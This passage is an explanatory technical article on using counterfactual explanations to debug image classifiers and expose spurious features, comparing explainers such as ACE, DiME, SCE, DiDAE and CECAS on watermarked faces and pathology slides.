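# Using counterfactual explanations to debug machine learning models and find spurious features

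## Counterfactual explanations and spurious features

A counterfactual explanation is a slightly changed version of an input that leads a machine learning model to give a different output. If a bank's model refuses a loan, the counterfactual explanation might be the same application with a higher income, which the model approves. Developers can debug a model by comparing the two versions. The output depends on whatever differs between them, and sometimes that difference should not matter.

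In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, for example, Delzer and Bender (2026) pasted a watermark into the lower right corner of photographs from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces. The watermark was bold in most photographs labeled "smiling" and faint in most of the others. They trained a classifier to separate the two classes, then ran an explainer (the algorithm that generates counterfactuals for a given model) on a photograph of someone who was not smiling. In the resulting image, the watermark is more opaque and the mouth is unchanged, but the classifier's output has changed to "smiling".

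One pair of images can't confirm a fault, and Delzer and Bender claim only that such a change hints at one. Here the suspicion was correct. On test photographs where the watermark was no longer correlated with smiling, a classifier of this kind was right 51.3% of the time, about as often as random guessing.

### The objective

The standard definition comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, who had people on the receiving end of automated decisions in mind rather than developers. Write $f_w$ for a model with weights $w$, $x$ for the original input, $y'$ for the output one would like to see, and $x'$ for a candidate counterfactual. The explainer then solves

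$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f_w(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The squared term penalises the difference between the model's output on $x'$ and the target $y'$. The term $d(x, x')$ measures the distance between the candidate and the original input, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to that distance. Wachter and colleagues solve for $x'$, raise $\lambda$, and solve again until the output is close enough to the target. The search holds the model's weights $w$ fixed and adjusts the input to fit the target, much as training adjusts the weights to fit the data, so any optimiser that can train the model can also find its counterfactuals. Because the search can get stuck in a poor local solution, they start it from several random points and keep the best result. The other solutions can serve as alternative explanations.

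For tabular data they suggest the distance

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of feature $k$ from its own median across the data. Dividing by it puts features with different scales on a par. Summing absolute differences, rather than squares, tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which makes the result easier to read.

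The counterfactual depends heavily on the choice of distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for the change that would bring each student's prediction to the average. One white student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With a plain squared distance, the counterfactual had an absurd grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. For the same student and network, the weighted distance above kept the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9.

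Useful counterfactuals are harder to produce for images, because the smallest pixel change that changes a classifier's prediction is often noise that people can't see. Methods for explaining image classifiers therefore use generative models to keep the altered image plausible.

### Spurious features and task features

In the smile example, the mouth is the task feature, a property of the input that should decide the output. Many papers call this the causal feature. The opacity of the watermark is a spurious feature, a property that predicts the label in the training data but should not decide the output. Spurious features are also called confounders, shortcuts and Clever Hans features. The last name comes from a horse that seemed to answer arithmetic questions but was reading the faces of the people who asked them. A proxy is a feature that stands in for another, as a postcode can for ethnicity.

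In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) formally define a correlation as spurious if it links the target to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way, however strong the correlation is. Some spurious correlations exist in the world. For example, waterbirds are mostly found on water, but water in the background does not make a bird a waterbird. Others come from how people collected the data, as when only the photographs of waterbirds carry a photographer's signature. More careful sampling would remove the second kind but not the first. Steinmann and colleagues speak of a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on the correlation. A spurious correlation in the data does not prove that a model uses it, so finding out requires examining the model itself.

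In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) call a counterfactual true if it changed the task feature and false if it did not. Both kinds flip the model's prediction. If the task is to detect smiling, an image in which the person has started to smile is a true counterfactual, and one in which only the watermark has become bolder is a false one. A teacher, which can be a person or a program, decides whether each counterfactual is true or false.

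In an earlier paper from the same line of work, *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) classified counterfactuals slightly differently, by whether the explainer had changed the task feature or a confounder. The difference matters when a counterfactual changes both. Under the 2025 definition it counts as true, even though the model may also be relying on the confounder. This is one reason to want explainers that change one feature at a time.

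### How ordinary validation misses the fault

Developers normally check a model on validation data held out from the same pool as the training data. If the pool contains a spurious correlation, so does the validation set, and a model that relies on the correlation scores well on both the training and validation data.

To see the fault one has to split the data into groups. A group is all examples that share a class and a value of the spurious feature, so two classes and a binary feature give four groups. Average group accuracy is the mean of the accuracies in the four groups, each counting equally whatever its size:

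$$\mathrm{AGA} = \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{g=1}^{4} \mathrm{Acc}(g)$$

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four.

Delzer and Bender, whose study compares methods of repairing such models, show the problem with Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images in which the task is to detect breast cancer metastases. They used images from two hospitals. One hospital's slides have a pink cast and the other's are more purple. In what they call the symmetric version of the data, 98% of the healthy images come from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous images from the other. They trained a standard image network on 800 images, validated it on 200, and tested it on 6,800 images divided equally among the groups. The uncorrected network scored as follows, in per cent:

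| Data | Accuracy over all images | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, correlation present | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Validation, correlation present | 99.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 |
| Test, groups balanced | 55.3 | 55.3 | 9.2 |

A model that identified the hospital perfectly and based its predictions only on that would score 98% on the validation images and 50% on the balanced test images, and the real network's scores are fairly close to these.

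The validation accuracy of 99.0% on 200 images means the network made two mistakes. Each of the two small groups has only two validation images, and the worst group scored zero, so the two mistakes must make up one of these groups. A developer with group labels could have spotted this, but only from two images, and the average group accuracy would still have been almost 20 points too high. Without group labels, a developer would have thought the model was excellent. Training accuracy would not have revealed the problem either, because the network had overfitted its few minority images and classified them all correctly.

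Delzer and Bender produced the severe 98-to-2 split by choosing which images to keep. They did not create an imbalance this way in their follicle data, which consists of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles. The task is to separate "primordial" from "growing" follicles. The class depends on the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. Accuracy was 84.5% over all test images, 72.5% on average across groups and 48.1% for the worst group. The group figures are rough because the test set has only about 150 images. The gap is smaller than in the hospital case, but still large enough to matter.

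Starting from a large pre-trained model helps only partly. Bender and colleagues built Camelyon17 classifiers on UNI, a foundation model for pathology images, with the same strength of correlation. Average group accuracy was 67.9% with fine-tuning and 70.6% without, compared with 55.3% for the network they trained from scratch.

### Two queries: open search and targeted edit

Group accuracies reveal the fault only if developers already know which feature to group by. Counterfactuals offer a way to find that feature, and developers can use them to query a model in two ways.

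In an open search, the developer asks, "What would flip this prediction?" The explainer may change anything in the input to reach a chosen output, as in the objective of Wachter and colleagues. In a targeted edit, the developer asks, "Does changing this feature affect the prediction?" The developer alters one suspected feature, keeps the rest of the input as constant as possible, and observes the output. Wachter and colleagues draw the same contrast between their search and a fairness test by Kusner and colleagues, which changes a person's race or sex and requires the decision to stay the same.

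The law school network shows why a counterfactual search cannot replace a direct test of one feature. For the two black students, the search changed race as well as the exam score, which is evidence that their predictions depended on race. For the three white students, it changed only the exam score. Wachter and colleagues warn against inferring from such a result that race played no part in the predictions, because a counterfactual shows only some of the dependencies between a decision and the facts. One could settle the question by switching every student's race entry, leaving the other entries unchanged, and comparing the predictions.

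Targeted edits also produce figures that one can aggregate. The paired shift is the model's output on the edited input minus its output on the original, averaged over many pairs:

$$\text{paired shift} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(\tilde{x}_i) - f(x_i)\bigr)$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the edited version of $x_i$. The flip rate is the share of inputs whose predicted class changes after the edit. Such figures go some way to meet a doubt that Wachter and colleagues raise themselves. They expect large-scale statistical analysis to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions can.

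A targeted edit can only test a feature that someone already suspects. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, make this point about earlier work in which human annotators helped to create faces that differed only in a known feature such as skin colour. That method takes manual effort and covers only concepts that people think of in advance, whereas automatically generated counterfactuals can reveal features that nobody had in mind. It therefore makes sense to look for suspicious features with automatically generated counterfactuals first, then test them with targeted edits.

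### Why not just use a heatmap?

The more familiar way to inspect an image classifier is a heatmap, which colours each pixel by how much it contributed to the output. One common method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the output among the pixels so that their shares add up to it. Heatmaps take little compute and catch some spurious features. Delzer and Bender show heatmaps for a smile classifier that clearly highlight the watermark.

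A heatmap shows which part of an image matters to a classifier, but not which property of that part. If the heatmap highlights a watermark, the classifier could be responding to the watermark's opacity, lettering or mere presence, whereas the counterfactual shows the change in opacity directly. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) makes the same criticism of heatmaps with regard to colour, pattern and texture.

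Some features have no location for a heatmap to highlight. *Explaining in Style* (2021) names size and colour as attributes that heatmaps explain poorly, and Bender and colleagues add rescaling, shifts of position and the absence of something. Two of the cases above involve such features. The colour cast of a hospital's slides covers the whole image, and a follicle's size is not a part of the follicle that a heatmap could shade. A counterfactual can turn a pink slide purple or enlarge the follicle, and a person can see the change. But somebody must first build an explainer that can make those changes.

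### A counterfactual describes the model

A counterfactual explanation describes how changing an input would change a model's prediction, which may differ from how it would change the real outcome. The difference is obvious with watermarks, since a bolder watermark does not change whether the person in a photo is smiling, but it is easier to forget in other cases. Wachter and colleagues also trained a network to predict diabetes risk. According to one counterfactual, a patient's risk score would be 0.51 if her serum insulin level were 154.3. Her actual risk might not change if a doctor brought her insulin to that level, because the method treats the variables as independent and uses no causal model of the body. Wachter and colleagues write that such counterfactual statements describe beliefs that "need not reflect reality".

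This is an advantage for debugging, since the developer wants to learn what the model does, right or wrong. But nothing in the pair of images shows that the watermark is spurious, so that judgment has to come from outside the explanation. Steinmann and colleagues point out that if the task were to classify birds by habitat, with the same photographs and correlations, the water in the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's own characteristics would be spurious.

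Sometimes that judgement takes expertise. Anyone can tell a watermark from a smile, but someone who did not know how pathologists classify follicles might see a small follicle made larger and mistake a false counterfactual for a true one. Wachter and colleagues note that a model's dependence on a legally protected attribute such as race does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, because the dependence may be justified.

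In outline, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Generate counterfactuals for many inputs, with an explainer that can change the kinds of feature one worries about.
2. Search them for changes that flip the prediction and leave the task feature alone, and put a name to what changed.
3. Edit that feature on its own across many inputs, and measure the paired shift and the flip rate.
4. Repair the model, for instance by retraining it on the false counterfactuals with their original labels.
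5. Check the repair on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, group by group.

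## Generating counterfactuals that can expose a spurious feature

An explainer returns only one or two of the many changes that would flip a prediction. Which ones it returns depends on the distance measure, as the law school example showed, and on which changes the explainer can make. So when a developer finds no spurious feature in a set of counterfactuals, the model may be sound, or the explainer may be unable to show the fault.

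### A model with two features

Take a model whose logit (the raw score, positive for one class and negative for the other) is

$$f(t, s) = t + 4s$$

where $t$ is the task feature and $s$ the spurious one. An input has a logit of −2, so a flip has to raise the logit by 2. Changing $t$ alone takes 2 units, and changing $s$ alone takes 0.5. Under an L1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes, the cheapest flip changes $s$ by 0.5 and leaves $t$ alone. This is a false counterfactual, and it exposes the model's reliance on $s$.

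Now suppose that $s$ is the brightness of the background and $t$ is a detail a few pixels wide. Changing $s$ by one unit alters far more pixels than changing $t$ by one unit, so say it counts as ten times the distance. Flipping the prediction through $s$ now takes a distance of 5, and flipping it through $t$ still takes 2. The explainer changes $t$ by 2, and the developer sees a true counterfactual that shows no sign of a problem, even though the model still gives $s$ four times the weight of $t$.

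An L1 search changes the feature with the most weight per unit of penalty, so here $s$ drops out of the counterfactual once its penalty per unit of change is more than four times that of $t$. A Euclidean distance spreads the change over both features. With equal penalties, the nearest counterfactual changes $t$ by 0.12 and $s$ by 0.47. With the tenfold penalty on $s$, it changes $t$ by 1.72 and $s$ by only 0.07, and few people would notice the change in $s$.

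One feature can also mask another. Suppose we add a second spurious feature $u$ with a weight of 3, and the search penalizes changes to all three features equally. The L1 search changes only $s$ for every input, so its counterfactuals don't reveal $u$ until the explainer is prevented from changing $s$.

### Why gradient search on pixels produces noise

The smallest change that flips an image classifier's prediction is often invisible noise, because tiny changes to many pixels add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose each number is scaled from 0 to 1 and the logit changes with each at a slope of magnitude 0.001. Shifting every number by 0.02 in whichever direction favours the new class then moves the logit by about 3. A shift of 0.02 is about five of the 255 brightness steps on a screen, and the shifts form no visible pattern.

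Researchers call such an image an adversarial example. It reveals something about the model, but it doesn't point to a feature that a person could name or edit. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues explain in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) that the objective of Wachter and colleagues is equivalent to a targeted adversarial attack, and that it caused no trouble in the original paper only because the problems there had so few dimensions. All the remedies below restrict the search so that it finds meaningful changes more easily than noise, but each restriction also prevents it from finding some spurious features.

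### Searching the pixels of a robust classifier

Boreiko and colleagues search in pixel space but restrict the classifier, using only adversarially robust models. Developers train these models on correctly labeled images, perturbed to confuse the current model as much as possible. Faint noise no longer changes such a model's prediction, so the search has to add something that resembles the target class. With a ResNet-50, a common image network, trained in the ordinary way, the same search reached high confidence in the target class without adding any of its features.

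Their search fixes a budget $\epsilon$ for the change and maximises the probability of the target class $k$ within it:

$$\max_{x' \in [0,1]^d,\; \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon} \log \hat{p}(k \mid x')$$

The exponent $p$ controls how the change spreads. With $p = 2$, the Euclidean case, changes appear all over the image, including the background. With $p = 1$, a few pixels turn unnatural, extreme colours. Boreiko and colleagues chose $p = 1.5$. The usual attack algorithm needs a quick way to project a point back into the budget, and none exists for this exponent, so they wrote a variant of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. At each step, it finds the permitted image that maximises a linear approximation of the objective and moves part of the way towards it.

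Eighteen machine learning researchers rated counterfactuals for 94 target images. They judged 38.2% of the $p = 1.5$ images realistic, compared with 33.8% for $p = 2$ and 23.5% for $p = 1$. They also rated 49.1% of the $p = 1.5$ images subtle yet understandable, compared with 41.5% for $p = 2$ and 34.7% for $p = 1$. The $p = 1.5$ and $p = 2$ images scored equally well on whether they had gained meaningful features of the target class. The researchers did not have to identify what the classifier relied on, which is what a developer would care about.

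The preference for changes on the object can both help and hinder debugging. Boreiko and colleagues count background changes as a defect of the Euclidean budget, and they measure how well their own changes concentrate on the object. But if a classifier relies on the background, a background change is what debugging should reveal. Their method did expose a watermark that ImageNet classifiers associate with Granny Smith apples, but a watermark is about the easiest case because it is small and sharp. Replacing a background or enlarging an object uses much more of the budget. Boreiko and colleagues note that some images need a larger budget because colour or shape has to change a lot, and they recommend letting the user watch the image change as the budget grows.

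The other drawback is that the method explains robust classifiers, while most developers want to debug a model that isn't robust. The robust models in this study classified about 58% of ImageNet images correctly, well below ordinary networks, and may well have different faults from them. However, the watermark finding also held for other ImageNet classifiers. The advantage is that the method uses no second model, so the search can in principle produce any image.

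### Searching through a generative model

The alternative is to leave the classifier unchanged and restrict the search to the data manifold, the set of images that could plausibly belong to the dataset. The explainer then looks for the nearest image on the manifold that flips the prediction. In practice, a generative model approximates the manifold. An encoder turns the photograph into a short code, a decoder turns codes back into images, and the search adjusts the code until the classifier's prediction for the decoded image flips. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) lists several earlier methods of this kind, along with others that allow only a fixed set of edits.

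A counterfactual can only show changes that the decoder can draw. If the decoder blurs watermarks away, searching through its codes can't make a watermark bolder. This is a practical problem with specialised data. When Bender, Kunz and colleagues built an explainer for tissue images in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), a decoder trained from scratch on 1,000 patches did not render tissue well enough to use, so they had to adapt one that other researchers had trained on pathology images.

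Most recent explainers use diffusion models to generate counterfactuals. Training adds noise to images in many small steps, and the model learns to reverse each step. It can then turn pure noise into a realistic image or clean up a partly noisy one.

DiME, the method of *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), steers the cleaning-up. It starts from a noisy version of the original photograph. At each denoising step it shifts the mean of the next, slightly cleaner image:

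$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(\mu(x_t) - \Sigma(x_t)\,\nabla L,\; \Sigma(x_t)\bigr)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and variance that the diffusion model would use without guidance. The loss $L$ falls as the classifier's output approaches the target class, and rises with the pixel and perceptual differences from the original image. An ordinary classifier gives poor gradients on noisy images, so DiME runs a complete second diffusion process at every step to obtain a clean image for the classifier. This makes DiME slow, as *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) points out. That paper's method, FastDiME, instead takes the gradient from a quick estimate of the clean image.

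Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, start from an adversarial attack and use a diffusion model as a filter. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) describes the steps of their method, ACE. ACE adds noise to the candidate image up to a chosen depth, well short of pure noise, and then denoises it. The classifier receives only the filtered image, and the attack follows the gradient back through the filter. The filter removes fine-grained noise, so the attack has to make coarser changes. A penalty on pixel differences keeps the change small, and a final inpainting pass restores the original pixels wherever the change was slight.

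These choices favour small, local features. The pixel penalty and the restoring of pixels both hinder changes to a feature that covers the whole image, such as the colour cast of a hospital's slides. Adding noise only to a moderate depth preserves the image's layout, so ACE probably can't do much to move an object or enlarge a follicle. *MaskDiME* (2026) restricts edits further, using the classifier's gradients to build masks that confine them to particular regions. These masks suit a feature like a watermark but seem poorly suited to a colour cast.

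*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) presents a related method that generates counterfactuals for any ImageNet classifier by regularising its gradient with that of a second, adversarially robust model. This filters out noise, but it could also filter out a spurious feature that the robust model doesn't respond to.

### SCE: explainers designed for more than realism

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that the field has been optimising the wrong things. Realistic images and minimal changes are what one wants from photo editing. For an explanation, a poor-quality image that correctly shows which feature the classifier uses is worth more than a beautiful one that doesn't. They take three requirements from older work on expert systems:

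- Fidelity: the classifier responds strongly to the change, and the flip doesn't exploit a local quirk of its decision boundary.
- Understandability: only a few recognisable features change. One clearly altered mouth is better than a faint mixture of unrelated pixels, even if the mixture is nearer to the original.
- Sufficiency: the explainer returns several different counterfactuals per image, so that a second fault can show up behind the first.

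Their explainer, SCE (smooth counterfactual explorer), works as follows:

1. It trains a copy of the classifier to imitate the original's outputs, with techniques that make the copy's gradients smoother.
2. It takes a gradient step on the copy, passing the gradient through a diffusion model as ACE does.
3. It restores the original pixels wherever the change is slight. ACE does this once at the end, SCE after every step.
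4. It blocks changes that earlier counterfactuals for the same image have already made. If the first one removed a bow tie, the next has to leave the bow tie alone.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the original classifier's prediction flips, then starts on the next counterfactual.

In the two-feature model, step 4 forces the explainer to change $s$ after it has changed $t$. This step would also expose $u$ once $s$ is locked.

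Bender, Herrmann and colleagues tested SCE on data that closely resembles the two-feature model. Each image in their Square dataset shows a small square on a plain background. The class depends on the square's brightness, but the background's brightness correlates with the class in the training data, and the classifier learned to use the background. They also pasted a copyright tag onto CelebA faces so that it correlated with smiling, and used Camelyon17 tissue images in which the hospital correlated with cancer.

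They measured how often each explainer flipped the classifier's prediction. They then tested each flip on a second classifier, trained from a different random start to imitate the original, because noise that exploits one set of weights should fail on another. The dominant-feature rate is how often the counterfactual mainly changes the feature that dominates the classifier's decisions, divided by how often that feature actually dominates, so it can exceed 100%. Diversity is one minus the cosine similarity between the changes that two counterfactuals make to the meaningful features of the same image. All figures are percentages for a ResNet-18 classifier.

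| Data | Explainer | Attempts that flip | Flips confirmed on the copy | Dominant-feature rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | ACE | 3.4 | 100.0 | 36.7 | 0.0 |
| | DiME | 31.9 | 28.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| | FastDiME | 24.0 | 36.7 | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| | SCE | 100.0 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 95.5 |
| Faces with tag | ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 70.0 | 1.8 |
| | DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 74.7 | 0.0 |
| | FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 86.6 | 0.1 |
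| | SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 81.7 | 30.9 |
| Camelyon17 | ACE | 56.5 | 29.2 | 12.8 | 18.6 |
| | DiME | 93.0 | 44.6 | 2.1 | 8.3 |
| | FastDiME | 77.5 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 8.2 |
| | SCE | 53.0 | 100.0 | 64.8 | 33.6 |

On Square, the three older explainers rarely flip the classifier's prediction, and when they do, they mostly fail to change the background that the classifier relies on. A developer using DiME would have seen no counterfactual that mainly changed the background. The same three explainers do much better on the copyright tag, with dominant-feature rates between 70% and 87%, although most of DiME's and FastDiME's flips there are adversarial.

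SCE's lead on Camelyon17 is smaller than the column of confirmed flips suggests, because SCE flips only 53% of the images. Multiplying the first two columns gives 53 confirmed flips per 100 attempts for SCE and about 47 for FastDiME. The confirmation test also resembles SCE's own method, which searches for a counterfactual using one imitation of the classifier and then requires it to pass a test on another.

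An ablation on Square shows that the penalty for changing many pixels isn't the only obstacle. Without the smoothed copy, SCE flipped just 2% of the images, because the search got stuck on flat stretches and in local minima of the classifier. When Bender, Herrmann and colleagues removed the pixel penalty and stopped restoring pixels, the dominant-feature rate fell from 103.9% to 25.8%. The two-feature arithmetic suggests the opposite, since a penalty on changed pixels should protect the background. Diversity also fell, from 95.5% to 6.5%, so restoring pixels may matter here mainly because it keeps the features separate and lets the locks work.

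The additional counterfactuals can reveal a shortcut. For a blond-hair classifier, SCE produced one version of a face with darker hair and another with altered male and female features. The second version is evidence of a shortcut. For a smile classifier, SCE covered the smile with heavy make-up in one version and outlined the face in black in another, without changing the mouth. The black outline is harder to interpret, because either the classifier responds to dark outlines or SCE has found an adversarial pattern large enough to see.

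The locks work by region, so SCE can separate a hat from a bow tie but not two features that occupy the same pixels. For example, the colour cast of a slide covers the tissue in which a pathologist looks for cancer, so locking one locks the other. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, add that SCE struggles to produce more than two counterfactuals per image because it masks the regions it has already changed. A third spurious feature would therefore probably stay hidden.

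### Disentangled diffusion autoencoders

Bender and Morik proposed a different kind of explainer, DiDAE (disentangled diffusion autoencoder), in January 2026, and Bender, Kunz and colleagues published a much extended version in October. DiDAE edits features instead of regions and doesn't search.

It starts from a frozen foundation model, a large network such as CLIP that turns any image into a vector $z$. A dictionary supplies directions $v_k$ in the space of these vectors, ideally one per recognisable feature. To edit feature $k$, DiDAE changes its coefficient from $c_k$ to $c_k'$:

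$$z' = z + (c_k' - c_k)\,v_k$$

A diffusion decoder then generates an image from $z'$. The decoder also takes a second code, computed from the original photograph, that captures details $z$ doesn't specify, such as pose, layout and texture. Without this second code, the decoder would produce a different picture with the edited feature instead of an edited version of the original.

To explain a particular classifier, DiDAE first fits a linear approximation $P(z) = w^\top z + b$ to the classifier's logit. The step along $v_k$ that lands exactly on the decision boundary is then

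$$\delta_k^\star = -\frac{P(z)}{w^\top v_k}$$

For the two-feature model this again gives 2 along $t$ and 0.5 along $s$. DiDAE produces one counterfactual per direction, so a large change to the background is no longer left out when a small change to a detail also flips the prediction.

The January version took twice this step, which turns a logit of −2 into +2. If a feature hardly affects the classifier, $w^\top v_k$ is close to zero and the step becomes very large. The October version moves the coefficient toward the boundary, to its highest or lowest value in the validation data, and uses $\delta_k^\star$ only to test whether the move is long enough.

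DiDAE is fast because each counterfactual takes one edit and one run of the decoder. Bender, Kunz and colleagues compared it with five other explainers on a single A100 graphics card, allowing two attempts per image. In the table, a confirmed flip is again one that a separately trained copy of the classifier reproduces, and sparsity is highest when the edit changes only one of the two relevant features.

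| Data | Explainer | Counterfactuals per second | Images with a confirmed flip, % | Diversity, % | Sparsity, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | FastDiME | 2.4 | 6.9 | 0.9 | 87.7 |
| | SCE | 0.02 | 92.1 | 73.3 | 84.0 |
| | DiDAE | 47.8 | 81.9 | 66.1 | 75.5 |
| CelebA, blond hair | FastDiME | 1.5 | 8.4 | 29.1 | 35.3 |
| | SCE | 0.02 | 96.5 | 22.8 | 29.5 |
| | DiDAE | 14.3 | 58.9 | 71.8 | 61.1 |
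| Camelyon17 | FastDiME | 0.43 | 34.6 | 5.1 | 38.4 |
| | SCE | 0.02 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 16.3 |
| | DiDAE | 0.35 | 58.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |

SCE generates 0.02 counterfactuals per second, so a thousand take about 14 hours. DiDAE generates a thousand in 21 seconds on Square, 70 seconds on the faces, and about 48 minutes on Camelyon17, where it uses a larger decoder and is only 17 times faster than SCE.

The quality figures are less clear-cut. SCE is ahead on Square, where the two features occupy separate regions. On the faces it flips far more images, but Bender, Kunz and colleagues report that it often does so by painting masks and textures that no longer look like a face. Such patterns can transfer to the copy of the classifier and be counted as confirmed flips. The researchers therefore rely more on how much the counterfactuals help to repair the classifier. On that measure, DiDAE leads on the faces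 and SCE on Square. The SCE figures for faces and Camelyon17 come from a single run each, because a run takes days. On Square, the diversity scores of both methods varied by about 40 points between runs.

DiDAE has a lower flip rate on the faces because the classifier uses both hair colour and sex, and an edit to one leaves the other in place. Suppose a logit is $t + s$, with both features at −1 and neither able to go above 1. Moving either one to 1 raises the logit from −2 to 0, the decision boundary, so the prediction may or may not flip even though the classifier relies on both features. A developer who keeps only the counterfactuals that flip the prediction would discard this evidence, but the paired shift would capture it.

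The features DiDAE can expose depend on its dictionary. For the faces, Bender, Kunz and colleagues built the dictionary from labels for blond hair, the task feature, and male, the known spurious feature. The diversity of 71.8% therefore shows that DiDAE can edit two given features separately, but not that it would have found the spurious one on its own. They also acknowledge that the model used to measure diversity on faces was trained on the same labels, which favours their method. For Camelyon17, they used a sparse autoencoder to learn a dictionary of 1,024 directions without labels, then edited the two directions that mattered most to the classifier. Diversity was 7.9%, so the two edits mostly changed the same thing.

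Directions learned without labels may not match human concepts. On Square, a dictionary built from the directions of greatest variation in the data recovered the two brightnesses but mixed horizontal and vertical position. On ImageNet photographs, edits often recomposed the whole scene, which makes it hard to say what changed.

DiDAE can also miss spurious features because it edits only $z$, while the second code keeps pose, layout and texture as they were. If a classifier relies on an object's position in the frame and the foundation model barely records position, no direction in the dictionary will reveal that reliance. This problem doesn't arise with Square because the researchers trained its encoder to encode the square's position. With an off-the-shelf foundation model, a developer could at least check how closely the linear approximation $P$ matches the classifier. A poor match would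 suggest that the classifier uses something $z$ doesn't contain.

### Explainers that avoid spurious factors

Some researchers regard spurious changes in a counterfactual as a flaw in the explanation and try to prevent them. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called CECAS in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*. For example, they consider a change in a traffic sign's content far more informative than a change in its shape when explaining why a model predicts "stop" rather than "go".

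CECAS takes the internal representation that the classifier computes from an image and trains an autoencoder to split it into a causal part $C$ and a spurious part $S$. A small auxiliary classifier learns to predict the label from $S$ alone. CECAS then runs an attack through a diffusion filter, much like ACE, with an added penalty:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \; L(F(x'), y') + \alpha\, L_S(z, z')$$

$F$ is the filter followed by the classifier, $y'$ is the target class, and $z$ and $z'$ here are the auxiliary classifier's outputs for the original and the changed image. The penalty $L_S$ grows as the two outputs diverge, so a high $\alpha$ keeps the spurious part as it was. A final step restores pixels that didn't need to change.

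CECAS produces cleaner images than ACE. When ACE turns young faces into old ones, it gives some of the women dark patches on the chin, which Qiao and colleagues attribute to the correlation between beards and age among the men in the data. CECAS mostly avoids these patches. On high-resolution faces with smiling as the target, CECAS flipped 97.9% of predictions, compared with 77.5% for ACE, and it scored better on the standard measures of realism.

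For someone debugging the classifier, though, the patch on the chin is worth investigating. The classifier may treat a beard as a sign of age, or the patch may come from the diffusion model, which learned from faces with the same correlation. Only a direct test of the classifier with and without beards would settle which, and without the patch nobody would think to run that test. In the two-feature model, CECAS in effect adds a penalty for changing $s$, so the explainer changes $t$ by 2, and the counterfactual looks exactly like one from a sound model.

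Qiao and colleagues' work supports this worry. They grant that the classifier may rely on spurious factors, but leave those factors unchanged because altering them often gives no meaningful or actionable explanation. As they raised $\alpha$ on the smile data, the share of predictions that flipped fell steadily. They interpret many of the flips at low $\alpha$ as "largely driven by spurious shortcuts". If so, the penalty removed the counterfactuals that a developer would have wanted to examine.

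The same experiment suggests a way to use CECAS for debugging. One could run it with and without the penalty, then inspect the images whose predicted class flips only without the penalty. These images would only hint at a shortcut, because any extra constraint makes flips harder to find, even if the classifier has no shortcut.

It would also depend on the autoencoder separating the two parts correctly, and CECAS assumes for this purpose that causal and spurious factors are independent, which is false in data with a strong spurious correlation. When 98% of the cancerous slides come from one hospital, an autoencoder designed to find whatever most influences the label could easily encode the hospital's colour cast in $C$, and the penalty would then allow it to change. Qiao and colleagues planted no known spurious feature in their data, so it remains untested how often CECAS keeps a shortcut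 out of its counterfactuals and how often it lets one appear.

Like CECAS, the usual ways of scoring explainers favor counterfactuals that leave spurious features unchanged. One common measure for faces counts how many attributes the counterfactual changed, and fewer is better. If an age classifier uses beards, a faithful counterfactual may have to change both age and beard, which worsens its score. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* concluded in 2022 that measuring sparsity this way conflicts with detecting spurious correlations. A developer choosing an explainer by its published scores should therefore check whether anyone has tested it on a model with a known shortcut, preferably one that covers as much of the image as the shortcut they are worried about.

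## Searching for spurious features nobody suspected

In an open search, the developer runs an explainer on many inputs, writes down what changed in each one, and looks for recurring changes that are unrelated to the task. Describing the changes takes most of the effort. A person can do it by comparing pairs of images, but this is slow, so some methods automate it with a list of concepts or a set of other classifiers. Those methods can only detect changes that someone has already named, so they may miss the unsuspected features the search is meant to find.

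### Choosing the inputs

Errors are a natural place to start, because a model that relies on a shortcut makes mistakes where the shortcut disagrees with the task feature. In Delzer and Bender's hospital data, the network's two validation mistakes fell in the same small group. But the data may contain no such errors. If all the cancerous slides had come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from the other, a network that recognised only the hospital would have made no mistakes.

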